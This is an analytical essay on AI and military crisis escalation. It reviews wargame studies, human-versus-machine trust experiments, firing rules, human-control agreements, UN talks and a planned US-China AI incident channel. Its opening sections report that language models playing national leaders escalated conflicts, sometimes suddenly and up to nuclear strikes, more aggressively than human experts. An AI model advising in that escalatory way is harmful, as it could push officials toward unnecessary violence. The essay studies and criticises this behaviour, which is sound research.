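Two studies from 2024, using models now long out of date, started much of this debate. Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base, the only model not further trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in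 a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, saw something similar in her team's experiments. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she told Politico, as The Decoder reported. She and her team suspect this comes from the training data, because people write much more about how conflicts grow than about how they fade.

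Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could reduce this tendency. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to write some private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent, so a relevant task seems to have worked much better than relevant facts.

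Part of the temperature effect may come from the scoring. The most peaceful actions scored −2 and a nuclear attack scored 60, so a random choice could raise the average far more than it could lower it. A less random model would therefore score lower even if its usual choices were no more peaceful. The study did not measure whether the lower-scoring countries achieved their goals. With less randomness, escalation still grew over the 14 days, but to a level about 40 per cent lower.

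Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a user can halve one model's escalation score by adding fewer than 50 words to a request. But a badly worded request might raise the score just as easily, and a staff officer who is short of time is less likely to try several versions of a question.

The goal a user sets may matter even more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with AI players at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In the game, two nuclear-armed countries had a long-running border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.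 The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that a game's goals may cause the escalation that other researchers attribute to the models. They ran each version only a few times and accept that their experiment can't settle the matter. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a list, so either the goals or the way players entered their moves might explain the results. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, changing only those two things.

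If they are right, the instructions officers give an AI adviser in a crisis need as much scrutiny as the model itself. The same software could give very different advice if told to find a way to win before a Friday deadline than if told to find a way to make the deadline irrelevant.

### Games with human players

RAND, an American think tank, has tested machine speed more directly. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe a wargame involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas, in which the players' forces included autonomous systems. Some players tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Because this was a single exploratory game, it can show how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

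In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another American think tank, ran a more controlled experiment, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. It recruited 29 people with at least ten years of national-security experience to advise an invented country, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. All the players received the same account of the crisis and the military balance, but only one of the two groups learned how much AI Purple used.

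In the opening round, both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and nobody relied on military steps alone. Players looked for ways to slow events down and allow time for talks. They also wanted more surveillance of Purple, though some worried that Purple's warning software would mistake it for preparations to attack. They thought direct messages could reduce that danger. CSIS found no statistically significant difference in how forceful the two groups' responses were overall, but players who did not know Purple's capabilities chose more moderately forceful measures, partly to test how Purple would react.

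By the third round, Purple had struck airfields, ports and early-warning radars. The players who knew its AI capabilities mostly chose limited strikes in return, hoping to leave a way out. Those who did not know hit back significantly harder, though still with conventional weapons. Some argued that Green had to escalate to de-escalate. Not knowing how fast or capable a rival's systems are may therefore be dangerous in itself. In this game, though, the extra force came after the fighting had begun, so the result is weaker evidence about what starts a war.

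The CSIS experiment doesn't support CSIS's broad claim that its findings contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival that used AI, so CSIS could not compare their choices with those of players facing a rival without it. With only 29 players, the game could also easily have missed a real difference. CSIS recommends that future games include a rival with no AI.

The game did not vary deadlines either, and Purple was scripted to escalate in every round no matter what Green did, so no diplomatic proposal could have ended the crisis. The players' wish to slow things down is informative, but slowing down could not have changed Purple's moves.

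Schneider has run games with people on both sides. A human opponent can respond to a concession or misread it, which Purple's script did not allow. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article by one of her players, reports that she has studied AI and crisis escalation this way for several years. The Hoover Institution describes a related series, the Maritime Crisis Wargame, in which experts from government, technology and business work through an imagined conflict. Schneider designed it to study how new technologies and conventional forces affect nuclear stability, and she runs her games around the world to compare how people in different countries respond. If American players tend to wait after an ambiguous warning but players elsewhere tend to fire, a game with only Americans will make the crisis look safer than it is.

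### Machine advice under a time limit

In the games above, people had time to discuss what to do, but a crew deciding whether an aircraft is hostile may have only seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* tested a simple version of this task on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had attended university, to make them more comparable with the cadets.

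Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong. The researchers also told participants whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

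The main comparison covers the easier rounds in which an AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9 per cent of these cases, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. These figures understate the effect of bad advice because they include cases in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent.

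Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of all cases in which the AI contradicted them. The rate was almost the same for cadets and the public. The crew of the Vincennes made this kind of mistake in 1988. Training officers only to distrust machines could therefore make such mistakes more common.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. For the public, the two figures were almost the same. The cadets' result gives some reason to hope that officers can be taught when to trust software.

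But it is hard to know how much of the difference between the groups came from military training. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, who were barely better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but they couldn't adjust for everything that changed in three years.

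The study also provides little evidence about time pressure, even though every participant faced a time limit. The researchers varied the limit together with how much of the aircraft was hidden, and their main comparison doesn't separate the 10-second limit from the 7-second one. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions*, hurried participants did rely somewhat more on AI, but it is still uncertain whether an air-defence crew would do the same with its own ship at risk.

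### What such studies can establish

In Payne's games, language models playing presidents read a description of a crisis and chose a policy. The software in Maven that classifies objects has to tell a missile launcher from a lorry in a photograph, so the models' warlike choices are no evidence of how often that software will be wrong. The games are more relevant to officers who ask a chatbot for options. Elbaum and Panter give the example of an officer at US European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. The officer might then pass the chatbot's bias on to a commander as staff advice.

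In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider defined a wargame as having human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Payne's tournament was played only by machines, so it doesn't meet that definition. League and Dawson want a wider definition because they expect people and machines to make more decisions together. Under either definition, a game without human players can't show whether a frightened minister would accept a machine's advice.

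Human players also pose a problem, because they risk nothing and their strikes kill no one. This could make them bolder than real leaders, or calmer, because they don't feel the fear that might lead someone to fire too soon. League and Dawson also point out that players feel pressure to do something during a game. A real government can often let a day pass without deciding anything, but a player who did that would feel he was wasting the time set aside for the game.

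Historical crises can be used to compare AI players with real leaders, but the models may have learned the outcomes in training. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened in the game. A model playing the Kaiser in July 1914 might go to war because it was trained on histories in which he did. Running the game a thousand times would not fix this, since each run would have the same bias.

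For these reasons, the share of games that end in war is not a reliable estimate of the chance of a real war. A comparison between two versions of the same game is more trustworthy, because players who are too bold will probably be too bold in both. To test speed pressure, researchers could keep the scenario and goals fixed and change only how long players have to respond. They would also need to let the two sides talk and reach a settlement, and to vary how much a side gains by firing first. If a longer deadline cut the share of games in which someone attacks from 60 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 100 games with each deadline to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Running those games might take a few hours with AI players, but it would take years with experienced officials, who would have to make the decision in a real crisis.

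## What can keep time for diplomacy?

A government in a crisis can give itself more time only if it makes waiting safe enough, whereas an experimenter can just give players a longer deadline. The government can protect its forces, restrict who may fire while talks continue, check its intelligence before acting on it, and agree with its rival on how to handle encounters. Some of these measures help a state even if war comes. With others, it could lose ships and lives unless its rival adopts them too.

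### Forces that can take a blow

Concrete shelters, decoys, spare airfields and crews who can repair a cratered runway within hours all reduce what an attacker gains by striking first. Even if only one state takes these measures, both can have less reason to attack. In the earlier model with faster targeting, a state lost 40 if it struck first and 120 if its rival did, so it had reason to strike once the chance of attack passed 33 per cent. If one state builds shelters that cut its loss from being struck first to 80, its threshold rises to 40/80, or 50 per cent. The rival's threshold rises too, because more of the sheltered state's aircraft would survive the rival's attack and hit back. If the rival's loss from striking first goes up from 40 to 60, its threshold is 60/120, also 50 per cent.

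The benefit may be smaller than this, because shelters also protect an attacker from retaliation. If the first state's loss from striking first fell from 40 to 30, its own threshold would be only 37.5 per cent. Shelters therefore improve stability most when they protect forces poorly suited to surprise attack, such as air-defence batteries.

Dispersing aircraft across more bases makes an attacker spread its missiles more thinly. If closing an airbase takes 30 missiles, an attacker with 500 needs 60 to close two bases and 300 to close ten. But the defender then has to supply fuel, guards and mechanics at ten places, and its aircraft will probably fly fewer missions. Scattered units also lose contact with headquarters more easily, which may tempt leaders to delegate firing authority, so spare communications links are as important as spare runways.

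A state that disperses its launchers only in a crisis may frighten its rival. In the earlier example, the sight of launchers leaving their garrisons raised a government's estimate of the chance of attack from 25 to 40 per cent, because a state with no plan to attack would move them only half the time. If that state kept its launchers on the move 90 per cent of the time, including in quiet months, the same sighting would raise the estimate only to 27 per cent.

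A rival can count a state's shelters and airfields in satellite pictures. It can't verify which aircraft are decoys, because decoys only work if they can't be identified, but it only needs to know that there are many of them. If war comes anyway, the protection is still useful, and its main drawback is the money and effort the state has already spent on it. Horowitz argues that a state sure of its second-strike force can accept slow procedures, and the same should be true of a state with well-protected conventional forces.

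### A naval force during talks

A government can also set separate firing rules for a crisis. Peacetime rules may leave crews too exposed, while wartime rules may let them widen the fighting on their own. Suppose a naval force is patrolling near a disputed strait while the two foreign ministers meet abroad. Its government might set these rules before the ships sail:

| Action | Peace | Crisis, during talks | War |
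|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an incoming missile | Crew approves | Automatic | Automatic |
| Fire on an approaching aircraft or drone | Captain, in self-defence | Captain, in self-defence | Captain |
| Strike a launcher on shore | Political leaders | Political leaders | Force commander |
| Send an attack weapon that nobody can recall | Forbidden | Political leaders | Force commander, within a set area and time |

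The automatic defences would fire only at objects flying as low and fast as an anti-ship missile, which would exclude an airliner climbing through 4,000 metres.

Suppose a missile appears 30 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second. The ships have two minutes, and their defences shoot it down without waiting for anyone. A drone finds the launcher on the coast, and software proposes a strike on it within seconds. The launcher will probably drive off within ten minutes, but the admiral has to ask the capital for permission to strike, and the capital takes 40 minutes to answer. During those 40 minutes, the other government might explain that a battery commander fired without orders, as Soviet officers in Cuba did in 1962, and pull the battery back.

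The launcher escapes, which could cost lives. If it has four missiles left and the ships' defences have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least one gets through. A larger threat would make the rule unworkable. If the force carries 80 interceptors and uses two against each missile, it can engage 40 missiles, but twelve launchers with four missiles each could fire 48.

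No minister could reasonably ask an admiral to wait for a phone call under that threat. The government would have to either move the ships out of range before the talks or decide in advance that the admiral may strike the launchers after a second salvo. Moving the ships takes time, since they need about two hours to cover 110 kilometres at 30 knots. Authorising the strike in advance leaves the decision with political leaders, but they have to make it earlier and with less information.

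The rules must also cover what the ships may do if they lose radio contact with the capital. If they switch to wartime rules, a storm or a jammer could start the wider fighting that the government is trying to avoid. If they may only defend themselves, an enemy can protect its launchers by jamming the link. During talks, self-defence is usually the safer default, because the ships can still shoot down missiles without that contact.

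Leaders also need to know how late they can call off an attack. Crewed aircraft can turn back, and so can drones while their communication links work, but most missiles can't. A government that wants to show resolve during talks can send aircraft, even if a missile would arrive sooner.

A rival can't inspect these orders, but it can see whether the ships strike back at once. Forty minutes without retaliation is fairly convincing evidence of restraint because waiting put the ships at real risk. A government could also publish the principle that only political leaders may approve strikes on targets ashore, without promising that they will refuse.

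### What governments have agreed about human control

President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

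The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quoted Xi as wanting AI to always remain under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

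Even if both governments keep this promise, it would do little for the naval force above, because a human approves the strike on the launcher whether a captain has ten seconds to decide or a cabinet has 40 minutes. Volný asks whether one approval would be enough for a whole operation, or whether a commander would have to confirm every attack. A clash between two drones might not count as a major operation, although it could lead to one.

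American policy is more detailed. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them. It exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, a distinction similar to the table's. It also requires a weapon to stop, or get its operator's input, if it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. But the directive sorts weapons by type and use, with no stricter rules for a crisis than for a war. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

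The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023, and Arab News still treated its requirement for human judgment as current policy in September 2026. It is unclear whether the department has revised it since. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Secretary Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. It also mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and skills as the military adopts AI. Congress has not passed either.

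The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. It has sixty endorsers, according to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. They accept that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses of AI, and that forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and includes no inspections. China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it has little direct bearing on the crises where American forces would be under the most pressure to act quickly.

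### The Geneva talks

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons move slowly because they include all these powers. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Before the November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

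Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported. Several formal meetings were cancelled that week because Russia objected over procedure, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

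On 21 November, after negotiating all night, the member states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explained that it could still be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

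The treaty the Red Cross wants would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the others. It could reduce the danger of a flash war if the restrictions limited where those weapons may operate and for how long. But its main purpose is to protect civilians, and much of the speed pressure would remain. A decision-support system that hurries an officer into approving a strike is not an autonomous weapon, so the treaty would not restrict it.

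### Checking what the software found

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Critics there warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026). Two days later, CNN reported that American troops had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error about its cargo.

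Approval adds little if the approver sees only the finished report. In a useful check, someone who did not write the report traces each claim to its original source, marks the parts that a model wrote, and makes sure that two items that seem to agree did not come from the same intercepted message. The checker also looks at how old the evidence is. Even a rule against using old pictures of a site might have prompted someone to look again at the school in Minab.

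The US Army could staff such checks with some of the people AI has freed from other work and still keep most of the reduction in personnel. If it reached its goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour and gave each one a ten-minute check, it would need about 167 checkers working at a time. Together with the 20 soldiers who ran Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, that is less than a tenth of the roughly 2,000 people who handled a similar workload in 2003.

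The check would still delay each strike by ten minutes. This hardly matters if the target is a building or a cargo ship, but a mobile launcher might get away. A government could require the full check before any first use of force in a crisis, exempt defence against incoming missiles, and let commanders shorten the check for targets that might escape once war has begun.

Checking intelligence slows a state down, and a rival can't verify that the state is doing it. The state still benefits, because it is less likely to start a war over a cargo that doesn't exist, and in wartime it wastes fewer weapons on empty buildings.

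### Hotlines and rules for encounters

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis. On 8 June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty by mistake, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area only to investigate. Without his message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the Six-Day War.

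A hotline does almost no harm if war comes anyway, except that an attacker can use it to give false assurances. The best messages therefore include something the other side can check, such as the point where aircraft will turn back.

A crisis call also helps only if the other side answers. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A call also can't help in the 30 to 45 seconds that Pakistan reportedly had to react in 2025. It is more useful after the first exchange of fire, because no outside body can halt rival militaries' weapons the way a stock exchange halts trading, so the two sides have to arrange a pause themselves.

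Rules for military encounters can prevent some exchanges of fire. In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships often shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised not to aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other's ships in mock attacks. They also agreed to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together and to meet every year to discuss incidents.

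The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail, which made it easier to sign. Each crew could also see whether the other was complying. When the two fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the October 1973 war, neither fired on the other, though it is hard to say how much the agreement contributed to that.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which militaries would share information about where they deploy systems that use machine learning. He thinks it could build on the existing US-China dialogue about maritime incidents. Copying the 1972 rules directly would be difficult because they deal with actions a captain can see, such as a gun turning towards his ship, and he can't see a drone's software preparing to fire.

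The rules would therefore have to cover behaviour that the other side can observe. Each country might mark its uncrewed craft with a radio signal and keep them a minimum distance from the other's ships. A surface drone moving at 30 knots takes about five minutes to cover five kilometres, or 22 minutes to cover 20. If a fault sent a drone inside the minimum distance, officers would have that long to call each other before anyone had to shoot. Both sides would lose some close surveillance. A state that planned to attack could ignore the limit, but doing so would give the other side some warning.

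### The US-China channel

On 25 September 2026, the Trump administration announced a regular dialogue with Beijing on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The announcement, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text as promising it "in November 2026".

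Most discussion of the planned US-China channel for AI incidents has so far been about AI systems that get out of control or carry out cyber attacks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems.

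In this form the channel could still slow a military crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. But on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, outside experts were still asking what counts as an incident and who would staff each end of the line. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the agenda for November, listed the deadline for reporting an incident among the matters still to settle. A one-hour deadline might be enough for a hacked website, but it would be far too long for two drones exchanging fire.

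It is unconfirmed whether the US-China exchange on AI due by November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, after a first round in September led by Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen five days earlier, but at a leaders' meeting separate from this exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the work to include a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but no published procedure shows that the channel is operating.

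Earlier talks give some reason for caution. When American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed their worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Yet in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

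### The cost of slowing down alone

Beijing's suspicion is understandable, because a state that slows down alone may lose if war comes. Egypt's defeat in 1967 may be an example, if President Nasser did call off an air attack shortly before Israel destroyed his aircraft on the ground. A minister who asks commanders to hold fire is asking them to take a similar risk, and the outcome depends partly on what the rival does.

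Restraint can also change how likely the rival is to attack. A frightened rival may relax when it sees a state slow down, but an opportunistic one may see a chance to win. Suppose, with invented figures, that visible restraint lowers the chance of attack by a frightened rival from 40 to 10 per cent and raises it for an opportunist from 20 to 50 per cent. The overall chance of attack then falls from 35 to 20 per cent if there is a three-in-four chance that the rival is frightened, but rises from 25 to 40 per cent if there is a three-in-four chance that it is an opportunist. Intelligence services have often misjudged which kind of rival they were facing.

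The objection is strongest when a state is both slow and exposed. Egypt lost its aircraft both because it waited and because they stood in the open. The objection does not apply to shelters, decoys, routine dispersal and spare communications, because they help the state that adopts them in peace and in war, whatever the rival does. It mostly does not apply to source checks either, as long as commanders can shorten them under fire. Automatic missile defence makes waiting safer for the ships it protects, though a rival may worry that it would also protect them if they attacked first.

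A rule that only political leaders can order strikes on launchers is harder to judge. A well-defended force facing a few launchers can adopt it unilaterally at modest risk. A force that could run out of interceptors can't, and its government would do better to move it out of range than to leave it there under the rule.

Other measures work only if both sides adopt them. A minimum distance between drones protects neither navy if only one keeps it, and a hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. Leaving launchers in their garrisons is likewise dangerous for a state whose rival has already moved its own. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, so governments will probably have to rely on smaller reciprocal measures.

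Reciprocal pullbacks can be small enough that cheating does little damage. One navy might pull its surface drones back 20 kilometres for a day and invite the other to do the same. If the other refused, the first navy would lose a day of close surveillance, and its drones could return in 22 minutes. Two governments couldn't trade limits on the speed of their targeting software in the same way, because neither could see the other's settings.
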